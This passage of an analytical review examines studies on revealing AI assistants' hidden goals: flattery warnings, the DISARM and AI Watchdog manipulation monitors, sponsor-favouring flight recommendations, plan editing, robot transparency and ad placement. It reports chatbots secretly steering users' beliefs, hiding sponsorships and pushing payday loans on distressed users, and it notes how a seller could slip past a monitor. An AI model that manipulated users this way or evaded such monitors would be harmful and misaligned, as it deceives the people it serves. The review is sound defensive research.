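| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in having been right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The effects in the first four rows are statistically significant but small. A difference of 0.18 means that in random pairs of one person who saw the label and one who didn't, the person who saw it would trust the chatbot less about 55 per cent of the time. If the label made no difference, the figure would be 50 per cent.

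The effects in the last two rows are not significant, and the researchers conclude that the labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. The evidence that its influence did not change is weaker than the title suggests. The researchers had decided in advance to accept that a label made no meaningful difference only if the confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. Only the effect of the longer warning on intentions to repair the conflict meets that standard, and the other three results in the last two rows are inconclusive. The fall in people's belief that they had been right is also nearly as large as the fall in their trust in the chatbot's performance. A safer conclusion is that the labels reduced the chatbot's influence slightly or not at all.

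Nobody can calculate what share of the flattering chatbot's harmful influence the labels removed, either, because no comparison group talked to a more balanced chatbot.

The explicit labels changed people's opinion of the chatbot, so at least some participants must have seen and understood them. The third step was probably harder, because the banner stated that the chatbot may agree with users who are wrong, and a person in the middle of a quarrel rarely thinks she is one of them. The researchers mention a related finding that people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them.

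The fourth step may have failed too. The labels did not change how understood and cared for participants felt, and the researchers suggest that flattery may work through such feelings. Although the label gave a participant a reason to doubt the chatbot's support, it didn't include the other person's side of the quarrel. If she disregarded everything the chatbot told her, she would be left with her own opinion, which probably favoured her already.

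### Explaining each manipulative reply

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested a much more detailed disclosure. In the study, 488 people asked an AI agent for advice on a topic such as overwork or whether to trust companies with their data. The agent had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful view of the topic, using tactics such as flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority. Before each reply, the agent wrote a private plan that named at most one tactic and one hidden incentive.

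An interface called DISARM used these plans to annotate the conversation for 238 of the participants. After the third reply, a notice interrupted them to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure it applied: emotional, cognitive or social. If participants opened the reply, they saw the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might be influencing them and the hidden incentive it might serve. The other 250 talked to the same agent without the interface.

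The tags and highlights address the third step, which is connecting the disclosure to a particular answer. One participant in a small preliminary study had "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how", and the tags made the pushing more obvious.

Participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the agent's target on a 0 to 100 scale without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78 per cent. Participants with DISARM also gave the agent a lower average rating for having good intentions (3.51 out of 7, compared with 5.02) and reported less intention to act on its advice (3.23, compared with 4.24).

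The timing or detail of the disclosure seems to have mattered. After these ratings, the researchers told everyone what the agent had been trying to do. Among those who had not used DISARM, the intention to act on the advice then fell from 4.24 to 3.63, which was still higher than the 3.23 that DISARM users had reported before they were told the agent's actual aim. People who learn an adviser's goal only after the conversation may already have accepted some of its arguments.

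However, no participant talked to a harmless chatbot, and someone who ignored every reply after the first notice would have counted as a complete success. The trial therefore can't show whether DISARM helped people recognise manipulation or merely made them distrust the chatbot.

Some of the other ratings hint at broader distrust. Participants with DISARM rated the agent one point less capable, although the tags were about its tactics and motives. Their belief that AI assistants in general have users' best interests in mind fell by 0.43 points over the session, compared with 0.06 points for those without DISARM. But participants gave the final rating of this belief after learning how the agent had deceived them, so it reflects more than the effect of the interface.

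A better trial would include an agent that gives honest advice. Suppose this advice moved people's beliefs by 10 points without DISARM. If it still moved them by about 10 points with DISARM, the interface would be helping people tell good advice from bad. If it moved them by only 2 points, the interface would be making them ignore advice in general. DISARM takes its tags from the agent's own plan, so it would have nothing to tag in an honest conversation. A monitor that couldn't see the plan would sometimes make mistakes, so the trial would also need to include some false alarms.

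Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is intentionally lying. DISARM comes close to this by explaining to participants, phrase by phrase, how a deliberately manipulative agent was trying to influence them. Participants who had just completed a tutorial on manipulation could also guess what the researchers hoped to find, and may have reported less change in their beliefs as a result.

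The researchers also classified the messages DISARM users wrote. Users went along with the agent in 40.5 per cent of messages, disputed its claims in 28.4 per cent, and confronted it about its motives in only 4.6 per cent. These figures seem to include messages sent before the first notice, so they probably understate how much users resisted after seeing one. Even so, the figures suggest that users who learned of a hidden goal treated it mainly as a reason to examine the advice more closely.

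### A monitor that sees only the conversation

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that had no access to the chatbot's plans. In the study, 150 people used the chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation on social media. For 10 of its 28 replies, the chatbot had instructions to use one of five manipulative patterns: flattering the user, favouring a brand, claiming human experiences, slipping in a topic that nobody had raised, or encouraging something harmful.

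A separate AI model classified every reply. In two groups, an animated dog barked when the model detected a pattern, and a message named the suspected pattern and prompted the user to reconsider the reply. One of these groups could dismiss the message, while the other had to write a response before continuing. Two more groups received a briefing on the five patterns beforehand, and one of them also had to write an example of a manipulative message. The fifth group had no help.

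| Group (30 people each) | Alerts on the 10 manipulative replies | Alerts on the 18 neutral replies | Manipulative replies that users flagged | Steered recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | none | none | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | none | none | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | none | none | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Alert, dismissible | 8.7 | 4.1 | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Alert, written response required | 8.9 | 3.8 | 0.7% | 63.0% |

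The dismissible alert was the only intervention that significantly reduced how often people followed the chatbot's recommendations. In one decision, the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had a lower Google rating than the alternative. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13 per cent of those with dismissible alerts. However, the two kinds of alert did not differ significantly, and with 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to establish which intervention was best.

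In the group with dismissible alerts, the monitor caught about 87 per cent of the manipulative replies and wrongly flagged about 23 per cent of the neutral ones. Judged by the script, nearly a third of its alerts were mistaken. The script was a fairly good guide, since two people who checked a sample each found manipulation in 88 per cent of the replies scripted to contain it and in 2 per cent of the others.

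Unlike the DISARM trial, this one included harmless replies, and participants made some choices after them. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues report only how often people followed the manipulative recommendations, so it is unclear whether the alerts also made people reject good suggestions, particularly after a false alarm. Following a manipulative recommendation isn't always a mistake either, because a chatbot that praises a traveller's taste before suggesting a museum may still suggest a good one. The researchers also counted unanswered choices as resistance. Across the two tasks, participants skipped 54 of the 300 choices that followed the last manipulative reply, so the comparison would be misleading if some groups skipped more than others.

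Most participants never used the button for flagging suspicious replies. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate outcomes. They may be, but flags are a poor measure of recognition in the groups with alerts, because people had little reason to flag a reply that had already triggered an alert. Participants who had to respond in writing received an alert for almost nine of the ten manipulative replies and flagged the fewest.

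### General labels compared with specific explanations

The disclosures that pointed to particular replies had larger effects than those that described the chatbot in general. DISARM reduced the shift in people's beliefs by 0.50 standard deviations, while the warnings about flattery reduced people's belief that they had been right by less than 0.10.

This comparison favors DISARM because its users had an easier task. They could resist the agent by keeping the opinion they already held, often on a topic that mattered little to them personally. To resist the flattering chatbot, people had to admit that they might have treated somebody badly. DISARM also combined a general warning, a tutorial, tags, explanations and a summary of the whole conversation. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which of these produced the effect, so the general warning may account for much of it.

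A specific disclosure can also fail. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some read that the suggestions came from someone who wanted artificially high answers, or artificially low ones. Others read only that the source may have wanted to push them "one way or another", or that the numbers were random. The suggested figures strongly affected the answers, and none of the warnings made a detectable difference. With about 14 students for each combination of figure and warning, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The disclosure in the dice experiment was also very specific, and it increased compliance.

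In principle, though, a specific disclosure can help users distinguish loyal assistants from selling ones, which a general disclosure can't. In the earlier example with 1,000 students, 600 heard "choose A", 400 from loyal assistants and 200 from selling ones, and A was the better laptop for 77 per cent of those 600. A label on every assistant stating that some of them work for sellers would help a student who had assumed that they were all loyal, because it would lower her confidence from 90 to 77 per cent. But it would lower her confidence by the same amount whether her own assistant was loyal or selling.

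Suppose a monitor checks each recommendation and performs as well as the one in the group with dismissible alerts. It would raise an alert for 174 of the 200 students with a selling assistant and for 92 of the 400 with a loyal one.

| | Students told "choose A" | Of these, A is better for | Justified confidence in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 266 | 170 | 64% |
| No alert | 334 | 290 | 87% |

The monitor makes many mistakes, but students who get an alert should still rely on the advice less than students who don't. A student whose old laptop is worth 80 points to her should keep it if she gets an alert and buy A if she doesn't. With only a general label, she would always keep the old one. But if she treats an alert as proof that a seller controls the assistant, her confidence will fall too far, to 50 per cent.

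### Who could supply the explanation

The provider knows the most about its assistant's instructions and sponsors, but has the least reason to explain them if it has a hidden interest. It could respond to a disclosure requirement with a sentence so broad that it applies to everything. Cain quotes a notice from the stockbroker Charles Schwab that the firm, its staff or its clients might hold positions in the securities it discussed. That could apply to any recommendation, so it doesn't help an investor decide which ones to doubt. Users can't rely on asking the assistant either, because a provider can instruct it to keep its objective secret, as the DISARM researchers did with their agent.

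An independent monitor would not share the provider's interest, which is why Poonsiriwong and colleagues kept theirs separate from the chatbot. Sah and colleagues' finding that disclosure creates less pressure when it comes from an outside source also supports this arrangement. But an outsider may have only the conversation to work with. The DISARM researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone and gave up. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.35 to 0.49, where 1 would be perfect). An AI classifier's labels barely agreed with theirs (0.01 to 0.11).

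The monitor did much better, probably because the patterns it looked for were easier to find. The chatbot had instructions to favour one hotel by describing it warmly in two or three sentences and the alternative in exactly one plain sentence. The monitor had instructions to look for several sentences about one option and one sentence about the other. A real seller would not follow the monitor's definition so closely, and one who knew it could avoid detection by writing two sentences about each hotel.

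Text also reveals less about goals than about tactics. A monitor may detect that an assistant praises laptop A more than laptop B, but it can't tell from the conversation whether the manufacturer paid for this, the shop is overstocked with A, or A is better. DISARM could identify a hidden incentive because the agent had written it down. Explaining an assistant's goal specifically and reliably would probably require a provider obliged to hand over its instructions and payment records, and an outsider to match them to particular answers.

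Outsiders could also help by giving people better answers instead of explanations. Jones and colleagues found that people learned to rely more on an accurate AI adviser than on an inaccurate one only when they got the correct answers from outside the conversation. A testing body that published how long each laptop lasts could help the student this way without knowing anything about the assistant's goal.

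A monitor can serve its owner's interests instead of the user's. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that their dismissible alerts changed people's decisions without making them report more awareness of manipulation, and that a company could use the same method to steer users. They call for independent audits of monitors, and they want monitors to run on the user's own device because a monitor has to read every conversation and could identify the people who are easiest to influence. Without an audit, a rival shop could set its monitor to issue an alert whenever an assistant recommended laptop A, and the student would find it hard to tell these alerts from honest ones.

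## Designs that make the goal clear during use

Besides using external labels and monitors, a provider can try to make an assistant's goal clear through the assistant itself, by publishing the rules it should follow, having it ask what the user wants, showing its plan before it acts, or keeping paid material out of its answers. Several of these designs mainly clarify what the user wants, so they do little to help a student who wonders whom the assistant works for.

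### Published rules of behaviour

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for their models, OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in what it calls a constitution. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec arranges instructions in a "chain of command". OpenAI's rules come first, then instructions from developers (companies that build products on the model), then instructions from users. The model may not pursue further goals of its own, including earning revenue for OpenAI.

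Anthropic asks Claude to trust Anthropic most, then "operators" (companies that build on Claude), then users, though this order is not strict. An operator can restrict what Claude does but can't turn it against the users it is serving. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and it should not manipulate them against their interests or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

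A student who read both documents would learn that a shop's instructions generally outrank hers, within limits, but she still wouldn't know what those instructions were. Recommending only the shop's own stock is probably acceptable, and inventing a fault in laptop B clearly isn't. Whether the rules allow an assistant to praise laptop A warmly and give B one flat sentence is less clear. In the experiment with sponsored books, flat descriptions of the other books were among the tactics most closely associated with people choosing a sponsored one.

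Published rules are also stated goals, and a model might not follow them. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models as assistants on a flight-booking site with sponsoring airlines. When the user asked to book an airline that was not a sponsor, GPT-4o brought up a sponsored flight in 79 of 100 trials, and in 71 per cent of those it did not clearly disclose the sponsorship. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how well current models follow current rules. GPT-4o also scored its own replies, and the three models tried as judges agreed rather poorly about concealment. Still, the test illustrates how an operator's instructions can shape an answer without the user's knowledge.

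There is no good evidence that ordinary users read these documents, or that those who do rely on assistants more appropriately. An experiment could test the effect of reading by giving half of its participants a one-page summary and counting how often each half accepted good and bad advice. For now, the documents are more likely to help journalists, regulators and testing bodies, who can compare a model's behaviour with a published standard. The student would benefit indirectly if these groups found violations and the provider corrected them.

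### Asking what the user means

An assistant can clear up a vague request by asking about the student's budget and how she travels, but such questions take time. In a large 2023 study of web search by Zou and colleagues, good clarifying questions improved people's search results and satisfaction, but mediocre and poor ones were worse than none. A question is probably worth asking only if the answer could change the recommendation. For example, the assistant could ask whether she cycles to lectures, since the answer could rule out half the laptops in the shop, and probably leave her favourite colour until later.

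A clarifying question reveals little about the assistant's goal, because an assistant serving the user and one serving a seller would both have reason to ask about the user's budget. The answer may even help the seller. Maier and colleagues varied the traveller's wealth and the booking site's commission. With a 10 per cent commission, GPT-3.5-turbo recommended the expensive sponsored flight in 10 per cent of trials when the traveller had $500, and in 88 per cent when the traveller had $200,000. The cheaper flight had a comparable schedule, so there was little reason to recommend the expensive one to anyone, even though a higher fare does less harm to a rich traveller.

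An assistant can also restate the task before answering: "You want a laptop under 1.5 kilograms for less than 900 euros. I will compare models but not order one." A restatement takes the student a few seconds to read, and it can settle the limits of the task, which clarifying questions often leave out. But she has to notice if something is missing.

There is some evidence that people cope better with missing information than with unclear statements. In *When misunderstanding meets artificial intelligence*, Chen and Zhang (2025) had 126 participants plan and write an astronomy column with either an AI system or a person working for the researchers. At scripted points, this partner left out something important or said something vague, such as "This option still needs consideration". In the regression results, vague messages damaged trust, perceived communication and the quality of the work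 more than omissions did. The damage to trust and perceived communication was greater when the partner was an AI system, but this difference, though statistically significant, was small.

Chen and Zhang explain that people notice missing information and ask about it, but may misread a vague message and carry on. This is plausible, and it would favour having the assistant restate the task, since a wrong restatement gives the user something definite to correct. But the experiment supports the explanation only weakly. Every participant received both kinds of message and completed a single questionnaire at the end, so it is unclear how Chen and Zhang separated the effects. They also emphasise the harm from omissions in their abstract but the harm from vagueness in their results. Finally, the vague messages were about the work, so the partner's purpose was never in doubt.

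### Displaying the user's goals

In a long conversation, an assistant may follow an instruction at first and later ignore it. *OnGoal* (2025) describes a chat interface meant to show users when this happens. A language model extracts goals (questions, requests, offers or suggestions) from each of the user's messages, merges similar ones, and checks every reply against the list. A writer who asked for a formal tone in her first message can see whether the ninth reply still has one. The interface tracks only goals that apply to a whole reply, so it does not handle a request to change the tone of one paragraph.

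The developers compared the goal display with an ordinary chat interface in a study of 20 people doing a writing task. People who had the display spent less time and effort reaching their goals and tried new ways of phrasing their requests. The results are encouraging, but the study was too small to be conclusive. They are also more about the effort of getting an answer than the ability to reject a bad one.

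The display shows the user's goals. In the earlier example, four laptops met all of the student's requirements. If one of them were a sponsor's, all four would still get a tick for every requirement. The student could use the display to spot an assistant that ignored her budget, but not one that chose among the four because of a payment. A row of ticks might even reassure her that the choice was impartial.

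### Showing and editing a plan

Once an assistant can book flights and move money, users need to know what it is about to do. One solution is to show them the plan and let them change it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent wrote a numbered plan for each of six everyday tasks, then carried it out step by step in a simulation.

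The researchers varied participants' involvement in planning and in execution, which gave four groups. Some participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, while others had to accept it. Some could approve, correct or replace each action as the agent carried out the plan, while others watched the agent work automatically. All participants reported whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

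The researchers chose three tasks with good plans and three with flawed ones. In the currency task, for example, the user wanted two exchanges, but the plan put both into one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it never made the second exchange. The table compares the 63 people who could change nothing with the 60 who could edit the plan and approve each action. The trust figures are based on the researchers' scores for whether each person's trust matched the quality of the plan.

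| Task | Initial plan | Trusted the plan (no involvement) | Correct result (no involvement) | Correct result (full involvement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | flawed | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Repay a credit card | flawed | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | flawed | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | good | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | good | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | good | 81% | 6% | 22% |

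People without involvement trusted the flawed plans 86 per cent of the time on average, and the good plans 87 per cent. He and colleagues suggest that the plans seemed plausible because they had a clear structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. Editing the plans did not help people tell the good ones from the flawed ones. On the tasks with flawed plans, between 3 and 27 per cent of participants in each group had trust that matched the plan's quality.

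That measure overstates misplaced trust in the credit card task. The researchers had rated the agent's plan as imperfect, so they counted anyone who trusted it as mistaken. But the agent got the right result 78 per cent of the time, and 79 per cent of people trusted the plan to produce the right result. The currency task is clearer evidence of misplaced trust, because about half of the participants who watched the agent make only one of the two exchanges still trusted the result.

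Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, though one participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Editing improved the currency plan a little but made all three good plans worse. Full involvement produced a correct result 56 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for no involvement, which was not a significant difference. Involvement also made the work more demanding and left people less confident.

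In one case, a trip to Japan, approving the agent's actions was more useful than editing its plan. The plan was good, but the agent then tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request, a mistake nobody could have seen in the plan. People who could check the actions got a correct result 22 or 23 per cent of the time, compared with 3 to 6 per cent for the others. Even when a plan states the goal, the agent's actions can depart from it.

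GPT-3.5-turbo is several years old, and a current agent would make fewer of these mistakes. People might still miss the remaining ones, because a better model probably writes more convincing plans too. A plan also mostly shows what the agent will do, not whose interests it serves. "Compare five laptops, choose the best, place the order" could come from an assistant working for the user or from one trying to sell particular products. The student would usefully learn from this plan that the assistant meant to order something, but not how it would choose.

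### What robots can show about their aims

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory drew on research on robots to propose a more systematic account of what a machine should make visible. Their model of agent transparency has three levels. The first level shows the operator what the agent is doing and trying to achieve. The second adds its reasoning, including the constraints it is working under. The third adds what it expects to happen and how uncertain that is. For the laptop assistant, these might be "I am looking for the lightest laptop within your budget", "I excluded two because they are out of stock" and "this battery should last a day of lectures, but I have few reviews to go on".

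Mercado and colleagues tested the model in 2016 with people directing unmanned vehicles. An agent recommended two plans for each mission, and its preferred plan was wrong in three of every eight missions. People chose more accurately between the plans when the display included more levels, without a measurable increase in workload. This result is better than the one for editable plans, perhaps because operators could check the agent's reasons against outside information, such as the commander's intent. The commander also gave the agent and the operator a shared goal.

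A robot can also state its limits. Cameron, Loh and colleagues (2016), in *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance*, showed 364 people a 90-second video of a robot guiding a visitor through a building. The robot could not operate the lift and had to ask for help. In some versions it mentioned its limitations ("I can't quite reach the buttons"), in some it gave the purpose of its requests ("to get to the robot labs"), and in others it did both or neither.

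The researchers measured ambiguity directly by asking viewers how clear it was whether, why, when and how a person might need to help the robot. On a seven-point scale, ambiguity fell from 3.5 to 1.9 when the robot stated its limitations. Stating intentions alone raised it slightly, from 3.3 to 3.7. Viewers were somewhat more willing to use the robot that stated its limitations, but none of them had the chance to help it.

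Neither kind of statement changed trust, so reducing ambiguity does not necessarily increase it. People seem to have been more willing to use the robot because they liked it more. Its manner may be part of why they liked it more, since the statements about limitations included friendly remarks such as "good thing you're here to do that for me". The statements of intention may have failed because they didn't explain the robot's limitations. A visitor who hears that the robot is trying to reach the labs still doesn't know why it can't press a button. An assistant's statement "I can only see this shop's stock" might similarly be more useful to the student than "I want to find you the best laptop".

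*Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2025) studied three qualities that resemble Chen's levels. Legibility is whether people can tell what a robot is doing, explainability is whether they can tell why, and predictability is whether they can tell what it will do next. In the first experiment, the researchers showed 322 people pictures of a robot on its way to a charging station and set each quality to high or low independently.

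Explanations, legible behaviour and predictability all increased people's sense that they understood the robot, and explanations had the largest effect. People did not judge these features separately, since making the robot more predictable also made it seem better at explaining itself. All three increased trust in the robot's performance, but only explanations and legible behaviour increased trust in its moral qualities. In a second experiment, 901 people watched a video of a robot that was either high or low in transparency overall. Trust in the robot's performance was 0.73 standard deviations higher for the transparent version, and moral trust was 0.38 standard deviations higher.

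The rise in moral trust should worry anyone who hopes that explanations will expose a hidden objective. People thought better of the robot's character because it made a trip to a charging station easy to follow. The experiments did not test whether either robot deserved the trust. A shop's assistant that gave clear reasons for recommending the sponsor's laptop might gain moral trust in the same way, as long as it did not mention the sponsor.

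The questionnaire from this work could still be useful in research on goals, because one of its 26 statements, "I am confused about the robot's general objectives", is close to a direct measure of goal ambiguity.

### Keeping advertisements outside the answer

A provider that sells advertising can keep advertisements separate from answers, as OpenAI says it does in ChatGPT. Users can then see which part a sponsor paid for without reading a policy or inspecting a plan. The separation can fail if users don't notice where the answer ends, or if the provider's interests influence the answer anyway.

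In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined where readers prefer an advertisement to appear. For each of 258 conversations, they kept the answer the same and placed a matching advertisement before it, early in it, late in it or after it. Readers compared these versions two at a time, once with a "Sponsored" label on the advertisement and once without. They gave 18,576 judgements on questions such as which version they preferred, which read more smoothly and which advertisement they would rather click.

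The researchers turned the choices into scores that add up to 1, so each position would score 0.25 if readers had no preference. Without a label, readers liked the advertisement best late in the answer (0.35), ahead of after the answer (0.28). With a label, they preferred it after the answer (0.36) to late in the answer (0.25). In both cases, readers disliked advertisements placed before the answer. These preferences are moderate, since the scores suggest that about 59 per cent of readers with a preference between the two later positions would choose the labelled advertisement after the answer.

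Readers therefore preferred unlabelled advertisements placed where they are hard to distinguish from advice. A company that chose its format by asking users which version reads best could end up with the one that reveals least about its goal. Labelling the advertisements gives the company less reason to choose that format, because readers preferred labelled advertisements that came after the answer and would also rather click them there.

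Readers in the study always compared two versions with the same labelling, so the results don't show whether they would prefer a label. They also knew they were judging advertisements and did not have to use the answers to decide anything, so the study leaves open whether placing advertisements after the answer helps people notice steering or make better choices.

Language models may be a poor substitute for human readers when companies test which format people prefer. Ai and colleagues asked eight leading models to compare formats, and even the most consistent ones changed their choice in about a quarter of comparisons when the two versions swapped places. Seven of the eight chose the position after the answer whether or not the advertisement had a label, while human readers' preference reversed depending on the label.

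Separating advertisements from answers, like OpenAI's promise about advertisers, doesn't address the provider's own interests. If a shop's assistant favoured the laptops with the highest profit margins, a clearly marked box of advertisements below its answer might even make the answer look more independent than it was.

### Asking for a neutral comparison

A user who suspects that an assistant favours sponsors can try to give it a different goal. Maier and colleagues tested four short additions to a traveller's request. The models, under instructions from a booking site with sponsorship agreements, had to recommend either a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one for $500 to $700. The table shows how often they recommended the sponsored flight. Anyone can download the open models, and the OpenAI models are GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o.

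| Added to the request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the effect that Maier and colleagues credit to the neutral table may come from the word "cheapest". The sponsored flight always cost more, so a model that followed the instruction could not recommend it. Asking for the cheapest flight without requesting a table worked nearly as well. To find out what the table contributes, the researchers would have to request one without saying how to choose a flight.

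Telling the assistant whom to serve was the least effective addition. Two of the open models recommended the sponsored flight more than 40 per cent of the time even after the traveller asked for an independent adviser. Giving a definite criterion reduced sponsored recommendations more, which fits the earlier distinction between an assistant's target and its beneficiary. But the user has to know the right criterion. Asking for the cheapest option makes sense when choosing between two flights with similar schedules, but the cheapest laptop may be a poor buy.

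The models also received both flights in the request, so they could not leave one out. In ordinary use, the assistant would choose which laptops to put in the table and which features to compare, so a table of five laptops could look neutral while leaving out the one that suited her best.

The study's main limitation is that it tested models, not people. It did not measure how many users would think to add such a sentence, or whether they would choose better after reading the table. The users who most need protection may be the least likely to ask. In a separate test, the models had instructions to promote payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans, and the user described being in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted such a loan in all 200 trials. Maier and colleagues did not try the additions in that test, and they doubt that someone in financial distress would shop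 around.

### The designs compared

The designs answer different questions about the goal, so a provider could combine them. The table leaves out warnings and manipulation alerts.

| Design | Question about the goal it answers | Evidence on users | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Whose instructions prevail, and what may the assistant never do to me? | No good evidence that users read or benefit from them | The user can't see the operator's instructions |
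| Clarifying questions | Has the assistant got enough detail about what I want? | Good questions helped people search, and poor ones did harm | The answers can also help a seller |
| Restating or tracking the user's goals | Is the assistant doing what I asked? | Less time and effort in a small study of *OnGoal* | A sponsored choice can meet every stated requirement |
| Editable plan | What will it do, and where will it stop? | He and colleagues found no better-matched trust and mixed effects on results | Wrong plans look plausible |
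| Stated limits | What can it not do? | Less ambiguity but no change in trust, according to Cameron and colleagues | A friendly manner may explain part of the benefit |
| Explanations and predictable behaviour | What is it doing, why, and what comes next? | More trust, according to Angelopoulos and colleagues | Trust can rise whether or not the system deserves it |
| Advertisements after the answer | Which part did a sponsor pay for? | Readers preferred this position for labelled advertisements, according to Ai and colleagues | The answer can still favour the provider |
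| Request for a neutral comparison | Which criterion should decide? | None, because Maier and colleagues tested only models | The user must think of asking and know the right criterion |
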